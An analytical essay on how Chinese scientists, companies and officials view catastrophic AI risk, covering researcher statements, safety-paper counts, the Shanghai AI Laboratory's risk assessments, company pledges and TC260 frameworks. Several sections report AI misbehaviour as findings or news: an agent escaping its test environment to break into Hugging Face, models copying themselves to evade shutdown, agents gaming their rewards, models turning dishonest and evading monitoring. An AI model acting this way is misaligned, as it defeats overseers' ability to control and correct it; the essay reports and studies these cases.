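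Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, complains that work on safety lags behind work on capabilities. He proposes an "AI-45° Law", under which safety and capability should advance together, following a 45-degree line on a graph of one against the other. This is a poor rule because safety and capability have no common unit, so a laboratory could get any angle by changing the scales. The law also leaves open whether a laboratory that has fallen behind on safety should stop improving its models until it catches up.

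Logogram suspects that Zhou took the idea partly from METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI systems, which had published a similar graph shortly before his speech. Western influence is also likely in the 2021 paper that Gao Wen and Huang wrote with five colleagues, the one that said an intelligence explosion would by default end in catastrophe. It named three sources of danger:

- models that nobody can interpret;
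- unreliable algorithms and hardware;
- "uncontrollability of consciousness".

These roughly match a Western scheme that covers whether people can monitor a system, whether it works reliably in unfamiliar conditions, and whether it has the goals its designers intended.

The paper's remedies are less convincing than its list of dangers. It suggests giving AI human values through evolutionary algorithms, which generate many candidate programs and keep the best. It then says this would be extremely difficult, and that the only way to reproduce human values is to emulate a whole human brain. Logogram calls the paper meandering and perhaps conceptually confused. The paper is still good evidence that Gao and Huang took the danger seriously two years before the famous open letters. But if Chinese scientists worry partly because they have read Western papers, their agreement is real but does not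 independently confirm that those papers are right.

Gao called AGI distant in 2024, but he may not have changed his mind, because he could think an intelligence explosion was far off and still believe it would be disastrous. Andrew Yao has sounded more urgent in his own talks. The 2025 Shanghai statement about AI systems that deceive their developers doesn't count as something Yao said at home, because he wrote it with foreign colleagues.

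Yao disagrees with Song-Chun Zhu of Peking University about the role of large models in future AI. Qian reports in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* that Yao expects large models to remain the foundation for later advances, including intelligent robots. Zhu told Yuan (2025), in *Song-Chun Zhu*, that it is a misconception that general AI is simply a matter of big data, big computing power and large models. He wants machines that learn from little data and act on values of their own, and he has designed a test that measures both their values and their abilities. He says the test helps with safety, but he does not warn about extinction in the interview.

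Zhu's scepticism would not be unusual in the West, where most of the researchers the AAAI polled also doubted that scaling up current methods would produce AGI. But he also argues politically that a "U.S.-dominated narrative" makes data, computing power and chips look like insurmountable barriers for other countries. Zhu sits on a national political advisory body, and technological self-reliance is government policy, so this part of the interview is a weaker guide to his private views. The interview is also not purely domestic speech, since the outlet belongs to a state news agency whose main audience is Chinese people abroad.

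The six compare as follows with Bengio, Russell and the other Western scientists who sign the joint statements:

| | Does the risk exist? | When? | By what mechanism? | What should be done? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang Tiejun | Shared | Later, around 2045 | Partly shared: machines outpace people | Partly shared: signed the pause letter, prefers defences |
| Zhou Bowen | Shared | No date | Partly shared: safety falls behind | Partly shared: equal progress |
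| Zhang Bo | Shared | Control is already poor; no date for superintelligence | Shared: loss of control | Shared: testing, supervision, international cooperation |
| Andrew Yao | Shared | Shared: urgent | Shared: deception and loss of control | Shared: red lines and limits |
| Gao Wen | Shared in 2021 | Later: AGI is distant | Shared in 2021: an intelligence explosion | Partly shared: technical measures |
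| Song-Chun Zhu | Not addressed | Doubts the current route | Not addressed | Build values into machines |

None of the six gives a probability of catastrophe, the fifth point, but the phrase "by default" in the 2021 paper implies that its authors thought a catastrophe likely if an intelligence explosion happened. The six disagree most about timing. They are not a representative sample of senior Chinese scientists, because Logogram picked Huang, Zhou and Zhang from among those who talk most about safety.

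### Doubts about an intelligence explosion

Evidence about less prominent researchers in China is thinner, and some of it is second-hand. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who agreed, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at leading Western AI companies, and nine were academics. Many were invited because they had published on self-improving AI or because another participant had recommended them. Twenty of the 25 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks.

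Participants who knew Chinese research communities said scepticism about an intelligence explosion was widespread in them. One, a professor from China, had raised the idea on Weibo, a Chinese social network, and found that "people don't think it's possible... they think it's years ahead". The professor added that Chinese AI companies just want to make money with AI and don't think about having it take over the world.

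This is weak evidence, and Field and colleagues call their international comparisons speculative. Anyone can reply on Weibo, so the professor was not describing only researchers. "Not possible" and "years ahead" are also different answers, since people who think an explosion is years away may still be just as worried as Gao was in 2021.

Participants described similar doubts in Germany and Britain, and the academics were more sceptical than the company researchers. One participant said that an academic who raises the subject risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Professors in Beijing and Munich may therefore have more in common with each other than with an engineer at OpenAI. Participants also disagreed about whether red lines are a good idea, and one company researcher expected verification to be "a nightmare". The red line on self-improvement that Chinese and Western scientists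 agreed on in Beijing would be controversial inside the American companies it is meant to bind.

Nine months after those interviews, Will Knight of WIRED returned from China and wrote *I Met With China’s Top AI Experts. They’re Freaking Out, Too*. In June 2026 he had attended a large AI conference in Beijing where safety was a major theme and one session covered recursive self-improvement. Safety also came up often when he visited laboratories and companies. He said the researchers he met shared Americans' worries about hackers misusing AI and AI systems getting out of control.

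Knight's account of the trip is calmer than the headline. He found people in China less enthusiastic about AGI than Americans, and more interested in making AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) useful and reliable. Some Chinese researchers warned that fast, opaque trading systems could set off a financial crash. Knight thought such a crash, or an agent on a hacking spree, was a greater concern than AI taking over. The line that AI "doesn't need a Chernobyl moment" came from Stephen Casper of MIT, who spoke at the conference.

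The interviews and Knight's report are compatible, because a researcher can be alarmed about agents that hack banks and still find an intelligence explosion far-fetched. However, a market crash is much less severe than mass death or lasting loss of human control, so Knight's report is better evidence that Chinese and American researchers both worry about agents than that they agree on catastrophic risk.

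The younger people who build the models may think about catastrophe less. Interconnected (2026), a technology blog, described visits that spring to Chinese laboratories, where few researchers in their twenties philosophised much about the implications of their work. When asked to define AGI, several at different laboratories said, "AGI is when the AI can replace me!"

Liu, the DeepSeek researcher, takes that prospect seriously. He specialises in kernels, the low-level programs that make AI chips run efficiently, and expects AI to write them as well as he does within six months to a year. He keeps working because other companies would build the same systems if he stopped. Liu clearly believes that AI will surpass people, but he worries about who will own it rather than whether it will obey anyone. He fears that a few technology companies will keep the best AI for themselves, and he particularly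 distrusts Anthropic.

Other Chinese researchers see self-improvement as a research programme. In September 2026, 35 of them published *The Last AI Built by Humans*, which describes five levels of self-improving AI, according to The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026). CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* (2026) reports that they came from leading universities and technology companies. This suggests that some people in Chinese AI think self-improvement is possible, though planning for it doesn't mean they expect it to be explosive or dangerous.

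### Company leaders on self-improving AI

Chow (2026) reported in *China races against US for AI's holy grail* that by June 2026 Chinese developers were trying to catch up with American companies on self-improving AI. In September 2026 Tang Jie, a founder of Z.ai, wrote that his company was still far from recursive self-improvement but that the smallest version of the self-improvement loop already existed. In two weeks, one of Z.ai's models had roughly tripled the output of the computing system that runs it. People still set the goals, designed the feedback the model learned from and reviewed every high-risk change.

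Z.ai had just raised 33.5 billion yuan and earmarked 60 per cent of it, about 20 billion yuan, for self-improvement, according to *唐杰发文：智谱实现了RSI的最小循环* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The company plans to train its next model in environments built by the current one, on data largely generated and checked by models.

In November, Tang called self-improvement a critical path to AGI and said it would create new risks for human oversight, according to Li's *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (2026). Zhang Peng, Z.ai's chief executive, signed the Beijing red lines, which include one on self-improvement. That red line would probably allow the loop Tang describes, because people still review the risky changes. But jacquesthibs reports that Z.ai wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and it's less clear that the red line would allow that.

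Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu (not Andrew Yao), seems more relaxed. He has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". In June he dismissed worries that Tencent had fallen behind and described the AI race as a long-term game (Deng, 2026, *Tencent’s AI chief dismisses lag concerns, says race a ‘long-term game’*).

Many people in Chinese AI expect a slower kind of self-improvement, which may partly explain this calm. Qian argues that American companies mostly picture AI writing the code for better AI, while Chinese scientists and founders more often think human-level AI will have to learn from the physical world. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, says that existing data contains only what humans have expressed, so AI must also learn from the results of its own actions. Zhang Bo and Zhou Bowen put intelligent robots at the last stage on the way to AGI. Qian adds that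 Chinese companies are short of advanced chips, which gives them a reason to like a theory in which computing power matters less.

The two pictures imply very different amounts of warning. Suppose an AI takes 12 months to build a better successor, and each successor needs half as long as the one before. The total time for any number of generations never exceeds

12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 12 ÷ (1 − ½) = 24 months

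so progress becomes explosive within two years. If each generation instead needs 12 months of robots' experience in factories and homes, ten generations take ten years, and people have time to notice problems and respond. A scientist who expects the second kind of loop can accept everything Bengio says about misaligned superintelligence and still feel little urgency.

Companies' statements don't reliably show which kind of loop they are building. MiniMax, another Chinese AI company, said in February 2026 that AI was writing 80 per cent of its new code. Qian points out that the company did not call this recursive self-improvement, although many Americans would.

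### AGI without superintelligence?

The impression of jacquesthibs is that Chinese companies take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence. Even this goes further than the older view of several experts, who long insisted that China wasn't "AGI-pilled" at all, as Thompson (2026) recalls in *How China Thinks About AI*. The founders of Moonshot and MiniMax have since named AGI as their goal, and Zhang Peng has said Z.ai exists to find out what AGI ultimately is. Some of this may be salesmanship, since Zhang has also talked about AGI shortly before selling shares to the public. The Chinese term *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能) is also ambiguous, and can mean either AGI or merely general-purpose AI.

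Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, has said that China wants AI to solve practical development problems, while Americans pursue AGI to answer philosophical questions about human and superhuman existence.

Alibaba is the clearest counterexample. In autumn 2025 Wu gave a 25-minute presentation on the company's path to AGI and then superintelligence. High Capacity, a newsletter on Chinese technology, calls it perhaps the most striking case of a Chinese company talking this way. Z.ai may be another counterexample, since its chief executive probably signed the call to prohibit superintelligence.

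Wu and the prohibition's signers both take superintelligence seriously, but Wu treats it as a product to build and the signers treat it as a danger to prevent. Chinese company leaders seem somewhat readier to treat it as a product than as a danger, though most do neither in public. Lee argues that a Chinese developer's most immediate fear is breaking the rules on politically sensitive content, which could endanger the business much sooner than superintelligence could. An executive in that position has little to gain by speculating about human extinction, so the leaders' silence is hard to interpret.

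When Chinese executives do discuss risk, they tend to discuss systems that already exist. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that a recent DeepSeek paper, co-written by the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, warns that the behaviour of AI agents can be "untrustworthy". Liang has named three routes by which DeepSeek hopes to reach AGI, so his name on the paper suggests that a company leader can pursue AGI and still worry about agents. The warning is much weaker than a claim that AI might end humanity.

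### After the agents got out

In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped the company's test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Other American laboratories had similar incidents. A Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, also exploited a loophole in a test environment, according to the American firm Frontier Security. These were real cases of AI systems doing things their developers had not intended, so one might have expected them to bring Chinese and American opinion closer together.

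In the West, the warning shots mostly seem to have given worried people a reason to speak. Employees of AI companies petitioned for help in pacing development, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, introduced their petition with the words "After the warning shots come the pleas". But most of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed had already been worried a year earlier.

The researchers Knight met in Beijing were already worried when he visited in June, before the Hugging Face break-in. He attributes part of the interest in safety to OpenClaw, an AI agent that many people in China adopted quickly and then saw go wrong. So the shared worry about agents seems to come from experience in China as well as from the American incidents.

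Afterwards, Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of Huawei, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to run into the kind of risk Americans were debating. He said Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" until they could "also feel the risks", though he acknowledged the need for balance. Xu didn't deny the danger, but he thought it would come later for China, and what he suggested was almost the opposite of what the petition's Western signers want.

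Wider opinion in China may not have changed much. In late September, The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) still said that many people there found doomsday warnings remote and distinctly Western. Nobody seems to have polled the same researchers in either country before and after the incidents, so scientists may have changed their minds, but this is unproven.

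The newspaper suggested that Beijing could respond to a rogue AI by simply switching it off, shutting down the internet and arresting those responsible. The less worried Western experts in Field's earlier survey also saw AI as a tool that people can switch off. To do that, operators must be able to reach the AI, but a professor at Fudan University in Shanghai told Knight that, with a little nudging, current models will try to copy themselves to other computers.

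## Safety research and company commitments

Many Chinese scientists and companies are spending time and money on catastrophic risk, which suggests they worry about it, although they may also have other reasons. Such work is a stronger sign of concern than signing a statement, because a research paper usually takes months rather than minutes.

### Counting the papers

Concordia AI keeps the main count of Chinese AI safety papers. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counts papers released between April 2023 and May 2024 to which Chinese authors contributed substantially. It includes only research on large general-purpose models and on AI models for science, which excludes many safety papers about smaller models. It also leaves out work on autonomous weapons and on protecting AI systems against theft or intrusion.

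By this definition, Chinese researchers released about 6 papers a month until autumn 2023 and nearly 15 a month over the next six months, roughly 130 in all. Concordia AI traced a large share of them to 11 research groups. A group qualified if one of its researchers was among the last two or three authors, usually the senior ones, on at least three of the papers. This standard is fairly easy to meet, since the head of a big laboratory can be listed on dozens of papers a year, but five of the 13 groups on Concordia AI's previous list had published too little to stay on it.

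The July 2026 edition counted 57 papers in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). It named 28 key groups. Single months are noisy, however. If papers appear at random around a steady rate, the rise between those two months is

57 − 36 = 21, give or take 1.96 × √(57 + 36) ≈ 19

so the underlying rate could have risen by as few as 2 papers a month or as many as 40. The rise since 2024, from 15 to 57, is much too large to be chance, unless Concordia AI loosened its definition in between. But research on large models of every kind also grew in those two years. If it grew fourfold too, Chinese researchers were spending no larger a share of their effort on safety than before.

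Nobody seems to have counted Western papers by the same method, so we can't say how far behind or ahead China is. Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025) judged China's safety field far less mature than America's in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* They are probably right, but we can't measure the gap from their judgement.

Concordia AI also works in the field it measures. It writes safety frameworks with Chinese laboratories, and its chief executive, Brian Tse, has signed an IDAIS statement. It has some interest in showing that the field is growing, although it published its 2024 dataset for others to check.

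### Who does the work

Universities do most of China's safety research and house 20 of the 28 key groups in the 2026 edition. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, the largest single contributor that EconoTimes mentions, co-wrote about one paper in ten. The laboratory exists mainly to support China's AI industry, and *Chinese AISI Counterparts* notes that safety is not its stated focus. Logogram credits it with much of China's best work on testing models for dangerous capabilities. He is less impressed by SafeWork-R1, a model that the laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, presents as safe by design, because its training looks much like that of any other reasoning model.

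The Beijing Academy of AI has done much less, even though its chairman, Huang Tiejun, has called for as much investment in responding to risks as in development. Logogram finds no sign of such a balance in how the academy spends its resources. The academy has contributed mostly by hosting a full-day forum on frontier safety in 2023 and the IDAIS meeting in 2024. The United States put it on a trade blacklist in March 2025. That may discourage joint research, but it can't explain why the academy published so little before then.

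Zeng Yi has backed his warnings with research. His Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and the Chinese Academy of Sciences produced tests for frontier risks, which Tong, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe in *ForesightSafety Bench*.

As of August 2024, Chinese companies published little safety research, which Sheehan called a notable contrast with American companies. The company groups on Concordia AI's list that year included the Asian research laboratory of Microsoft, an American company, and a ByteDance team whose relevant work was done by researchers based in the United States.

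Companies have done more since. In 2025 Alibaba published a report on how it aligns its models, attacks them to find weaknesses and screens their content, according to *AI Safety in China #20*. In October 2026 ByteDance's AI research unit, Seed, announced a department for alignment and preparedness. Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* (2026) cites a Chinese report that no other frontier laboratory in China has such a department. AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026) reports that the department is looking for 10 researchers worldwide, a modest start for a company of ByteDance's size. Also in October, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported on DeepSeek's efforts to stop agents from gaming their training rewards and on Moonshot's restrictions on using its Kimi models for cyberattacks.

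These may still be exceptions. After Shanghai's World AI Conference in July 2026, Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) found that Chinese frontier laboratories generally treated safety as a matter of complying with rules rather than as a research priority. Several people told Asia Society's visitors that American limits on chip exports left laboratories with less computing power for testing. That is plausible, but it is also a convenient explanation to give Americans, and a laboratory short of chips still decides how much of its computing power to use for testing.

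### What the papers are about

Concordia AI sorts papers mainly by technique, such as alignment or robustness (making a system withstand attacks). The danger an author has in mind is a separate matter. Regrouped by danger, the papers that Concordia AI describes look roughly like this:

| Danger | Examples of what Chinese researchers study |
|---|---|
| Loss of control | Deception, power-seeking, self-replication, weaker systems correcting stronger ones |
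| Misuse | Help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks, safer protein-design models |
| Content and reliability | Watermarks, deepfake detection, conformity with Chinese values, hijacked shopping agents |

In 2024 alignment was the most common subject, and few papers tried to explain what happens inside frontier models. Tianjin University already had tests for power-seeking and "self-awareness". In 2025 Concordia AI's newsletter highlighted papers on AI deception in *AI Safety in China #21* and on measuring the risk that agents copy themselves in *AI Safety in China #23*. In 2026 *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* also highlighted research on the inner workings of models and the security of agents.

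Many papers belong in more than one row, and the share in each is unclear. A "jailbreak" is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety training. Making a model harder to jailbreak makes it harder to extract both instructions for a pathogen and forbidden remarks about the Party. Alignment research is similarly mixed. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's FLAMES benchmark, for example, tests both whether models are harmless in the usual sense and whether they respect Chinese values such as harmony. A count of "alignment papers" is therefore weak evidence of how many researchers fear losing control of AI.

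More papers haven't necessarily made models safer either. In May 2026 Concordia AI reported, based on its own monitoring of frontier models, that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety on loss of control had stagnated.

### The Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk assessments

The most substantial Chinese work on catastrophic risk is probably a series of tests by the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The lab first wrote a framework with Concordia AI that sets two lines for each kind of risk. Crossing a yellow line is an early warning that calls for stronger safeguards. A red line marks an unacceptable outcome, and a model that crosses one should face limits on its development and release. The assessors consider where people will use the model, who or what might cause harm, and what the model can do.

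In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* gave results for Chinese and foreign models in seven areas: cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, persuasion, deception, uncontrolled AI research, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems. It reported that no model crossed a red line, and none crossed even the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. For deception and self-replication, most models were in the green zone, but some reasoning models were in the yellow zone.

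The reassuring result on cyberattacks was soon outdated. Nine months later, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking abilities. In August 2026, Concordia AI announced that risk scores on its monitoring platform had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) updated five of the seven areas in February, including three that concern loss of control (deception, uncontrolled research and self-replication). Their main list has 13 models, eight Chinese and five American. They found that models could become dishonest about unrelated subjects when as little as 1 to 5 per cent of the training data was flawed. Agents that learned from their own past work often picked up ways to game their goals, and written reminders to behave safely gave only superficial protection.

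The self-replication test used older models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each agent had to keep an online service running while an automated process kept shutting down copies of it. Of 21 model versions, 18 launched extra copies at least some of the time, but only seven ever set up a separate copy that would escape the shutdowns. Liu and colleagues write of "existential threats" and self-preservation, but the instructions told the agents to keep the service available, so an agent that copied itself was carrying out its assigned task. As support for the claim in the 2025 Shanghai statement, the test is decent evidence that some systems can undermine human control but weak evidence that they tend to.

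The assessments are better evidence of agreement between scientists than most signatures are. The laboratory chose to test for many of the same dangers as American and British evaluators, and used software from Britain's AI Security Institute. Elmgren and colleagues note that Chinese evaluators had previously paid little attention to risks such as deception, and they cite Jack Clark of Anthropic, who sees closer convergence in both the risks and the methods. The convergence is real, but it concerns what people test rather than how likely they think a catastrophe is. Zhou Bowen, who did not sign the Shanghai statement, is a co-author of the 2026 update.

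### What companies promised and published

At an intergovernmental summit in Seoul in May 2024, Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) became the first Chinese company to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Signers promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to explain how the company would assess severe risks and which levels of risk it would find intolerable. Signers also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those levels.

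By October 2025 none of the Chinese signers had fulfilled the commitments, according to Elmgren and colleagues, who called compliance worldwide "patchy". A month later the *International AI Safety Report* counted at least 12 companies with frontier safety frameworks, more than double the number at the start of the year. About twenty companies had signed the Seoul commitments by then, so several had probably not published one. Western companies did better than Chinese ones at publishing frameworks, but a company can publish a framework and then ignore it.

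The larger Chinese pledge came in December 2024, when 17 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed safety commitments coordinated by China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models, protect data and infrastructure, be more transparent, and support research on frontier safety. Elmgren and colleagues found the text very similar to the Seoul commitments. The pledge reappeared under CnAISDA's name at the World AI Conference in July 2025, with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks but without DeepSeek.

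A reader called this account "highly misleading" in a comment under the article. The reader wrote that the second text was only the alliance's plan for future work, which no company was due to sign yet. The reader added that DeepSeek and others had just disclosed how they had carried out the first. If that is right, DeepSeek's absence from the second text means very little. The disclosures don't help the case for the Chinese companies that signed at Seoul, because they concerned a different pledge.

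Companies can describe their safety procedures without publishing safety results for individual models, and most Chinese companies seem not to publish such results. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that SemiAnalysis, a Californian research firm, examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. SemiAnalysis could match published safety results to 31 of them, or 3.6 per cent, and the results for only nine were available by launch.

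That figure probably makes the companies look worse than they are. A company that releases a model in ten sizes and publishes test results only for the largest scores 10 per cent, and many of the 857 models came out before any company had made a commitment. The companies may also have run tests privately. Nine results published by launch in nearly six years is still poor, but without a matching count of Western releases, the figure can't show that Western companies are more open.

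Z.ai published a framework with Concordia AI in November 2026, 21 months after the Seoul deadline. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) address models whose parameters anyone can download. They recommend judging such a model by the most harmful version a well-equipped attacker could make of it, because a small number of harmful examples can undo its safety training. They also recommend that developers re-evaluate any model that crosses a red line before releasing it. Z.ai had already followed some of this advice with its GLM-5.3 model. Vetted security partners tested the model first, then the company widened access, and it published the full parameters only after safety evaluations.

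The framework is a set of recommendations to developers in general, so it may not count as the promise Zhipu made at Seoul. Its list of risks also covers misuse and accidents but deliberately leaves out loss of control. Tse and colleagues say there is no substantial evidence that releasing a model openly makes this danger worse than releasing it behind a company's own service. This argument is reasonable but incomplete. They also warn that flaws in an open model, including an ability to game monitoring, spread to everything built on it, and that nobody can force users to install a fix. An open model that resists its operators would presumably be harder to deal with for the same reasons.

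### Other reasons to write a safety paper

A researcher who publishes on AI safety may not be worried about catastrophe. Money is another possible motive, though independent researchers would earn little. Nick Corvino wrote in an October 2026 essay, summarised by EconoTimes, that they have "basically no money" and few full-time jobs open to them. He argues that the rules on charities and foreign funding push safety work into established institutions. State grants may attract university groups to the subject, but there are no good figures for those grants.

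A more likely motive is to publish internationally. Sheehan observed that Chinese safety papers often built on work from Western universities. Extending a well-known Western result is a sensible way to get into a leading conference, even for researchers who don't fear the danger it describes. Logogram thinks the wish for status that may motivate some speeches could also motivate papers. Either motive would lead Chinese and Western researchers to write about the same subjects without sharing the same beliefs.

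Companies also have a commercial reason to do safety research, since customers don't want to buy agents that strangers can hijack. They must also satisfy regulators who, according to Asia Society, care mainly about information security and politically sensitive content. These motives explain research on jailbreaks and watermarks much better than they explain papers on self-replication or on models that pretend to share their trainers' goals, which help little with sales or censors. Those papers are the best evidence that some Chinese researchers take loss of control seriously, though curiosity can also lead people to study dangers they think are unlikely.

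They also involve people who did not sign the first four joint IDAIS statements. The 2026 papers by Liu and colleagues and Tong and colleagues have 42 authors between them, and only two, Lu Chaochao and Zeng Yi, signed any of those statements. Some of the other 40 are probably junior researchers who work on whatever their supervisors assign.

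## How Chinese officials describe AI risk

Chinese officials have less room to speculate than scientists, because readers may treat what officials write as policy. They have still written about AI escaping human control. In October 2023 they gave it a single clause, and by November 2026 they had described it as a possible threat to human survival. Most of their texts give more space to misuse, forbidden content, national security, dependence on foreign technology and every country's right to develop AI.

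### The 2023 Initiative and the Third Plenum

Xi Jinping announced China's first major statement on AI governance in October 2023. The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023) warns of "unpredictable risks and complicated challenges" and asks countries to "put equal emphasis on development and security". It is mostly concerned with misuse by terrorists and criminal gangs, or by states that spread disinformation and interfere in other countries' affairs.

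Chinese officials were more pointed about foreign control of technology. The *Global AI Governance Initiative* opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to hold other countries back. It also opposes technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures". The United States had restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022 and tightened the limits the same week Xi spoke. IAPP's *China launches Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) highlights the claim that countries have "equal rights" to develop AI, whatever their "size, strength or social system".

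The document calls on organisations that develop AI to make it easier to explain and predict, use more accurate data and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Only the last clause is about human control, and someone could agree with it whether they feared superintelligence or had never thought about it.

In July 2024 the Party's Central Committee, a few hundred of its most senior members, adopted a decision on reform at a meeting known as the Third Plenum. In a passage about the internet and public opinion, the Committee promised to improve how China develops and manages generative AI. In a passage about public safety, which also covers disasters, food and medicines, it promised to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". It didn't name the dangers that the oversight should cover, but it was instructing China's own ministries, whereas the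 Initiative was an appeal to other countries.

### Three versions of a safety framework

Two months later, the cybersecurity standards committee TC260 published a list of AI risks in its *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024). Many are familiar, such as biased algorithms, poisoned data and fake content. The committee also warned that AI could help people without expert knowledge make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It listed dependence on foreign suppliers as a safety risk too, because other countries could cut off chips, software and tools.

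The drafters put loss of control last in the catalogue, as one of the ethical risks. According to the Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report, they could not rule out that future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control. For ethical risks, they recommended filtering training data, checking outputs and fitting AI in critical sectors with emergency controls. Emergency controls are sensible in a power station, for example, but would do little to stop a model that had already copied itself elsewhere.

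The committee gave loss of control a more prominent place in version 2.0, published in September 2025. It added that AI might make a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence, then acquire resources and seek power. It also added a principle, "trusted application, preventing loss of control", which made the danger part of the framework's aims as well as its list of risks. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from a European project that tracks Chinese standards, describes a finer classification of risks and new principles for grading them.

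*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found growing concern about both loss of control and the abuse of open-source models. The Party also kept its older "unwavering focus" on the content of information.

Experts who explained version 2.0 of the framework on the regulator's website were blunter than its drafters. According to China Daily, Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory called the change a "major leap" in the logic of governance. He said the framework was meant to protect national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival. Such commentary shows how an expert close to the process understands the framework, but it adds no obligations.

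TC260 issued version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework in 2026, keeping the sentence from version 1.0 that puts equal emphasis on development and security. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the yearly updates as a way for the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, to keep its influence over AI without rushing out new binding laws.

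The frameworks are advice, and TC260 has written far more exact rules elsewhere. Its 2024 security requirements for generative AI, quoted by Wasil and Durgin, require companies to suspend a user's service if the user enters illegal or "unhealthy" material three times in a row or five times in a day. For models that can deceive people or copy themselves, the same document calls only for "caution". An inspector could check whether a company had suspended a user much more easily than whether it had been cautious.

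### Xi on losing control

The government's next big diplomatic text came out in July 2025, between the first two versions of the framework. Xinhua's *China’s Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which gives the full text, opens by calling AI "an international public good that benefits mankind". Only one of the plan's 13 points is mainly about safety. That point calls for risk assessments, different rules for different levels of risk, and sharing information about threats, but it doesn't describe an AI that escapes control. Most of the other points are about spreading the technology, for example through infrastructure, data and help for poorer countries.

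In 2024 and 2025, the Chinese state wrote more about runaway AI for its own technicians than for foreign governments. This is some evidence that Chinese officials do not raise the subject mainly to please Western audiences.

Xi raised AI risk in person at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. The second of four "observations" in Xi (2026), *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System For Global AI Governance*, is about risk. He called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to prevent malicious use and "ensure that AI is always under human control". Near the end, he added that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control".

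Five specialists discussed the speech in DigiChina's *Forum*. One of them, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, said it contained Xi's first known mention of loss of control in connection with AI. He had used the phrase in January, but about future technologies in general. She warned that "control" in Chinese AI policy can also mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. She thinks it's not yet clear that China's leaders worry about alignment as Western safety researchers understand it. An essay published in the Party's main theory journal the day before the speech used a broader idea of human control, which included preserving people's own judgement and power.

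Xi also spoke of "inherent and secondary" risks. Arcesati thought "inherent" might refer to flaws in the design of models. The two words resemble the categories in version 2.0 of the framework, so Xi's speechwriters may have borrowed them from the standards committee. If they did, the wording is weaker evidence of what Xi himself fears, but it suggests that someone in his office reads the committee's work.

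Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group said Chinese leaders used to leave AI safety to the end of their remarks or give it "a dutiful nod". She thought they now gave it more prominence partly because Chinese models were approaching the frontier, and partly because a country that wants to lead on AI has to engage with other countries' concerns. She left open whether the shift was strategic or opportunistic.

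Xi's speech was much more specific about development than about safety. He promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries. He gave no number, deadline or responsible agency for preventing loss of control. Immediately after calling for human control, he asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI* (Ng and Chan, 2026) described this remark as a complaint about American limits on sharing technology.

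Two days later, the website of *Qiushi* (求是, "Seeking Truth"), the Party's theory journal, published a commentary on what it would mean for AI to advance steadily. *让人工智能这匹千里马既跑得快又跑得稳* (2026) lists the risks as algorithmic bias, "information cocoons" that confine people to one point of view, and the abuse of data. It mentions keeping risks controllable but not the chance of AI escaping control, the subject of the speech's most novel phrase.

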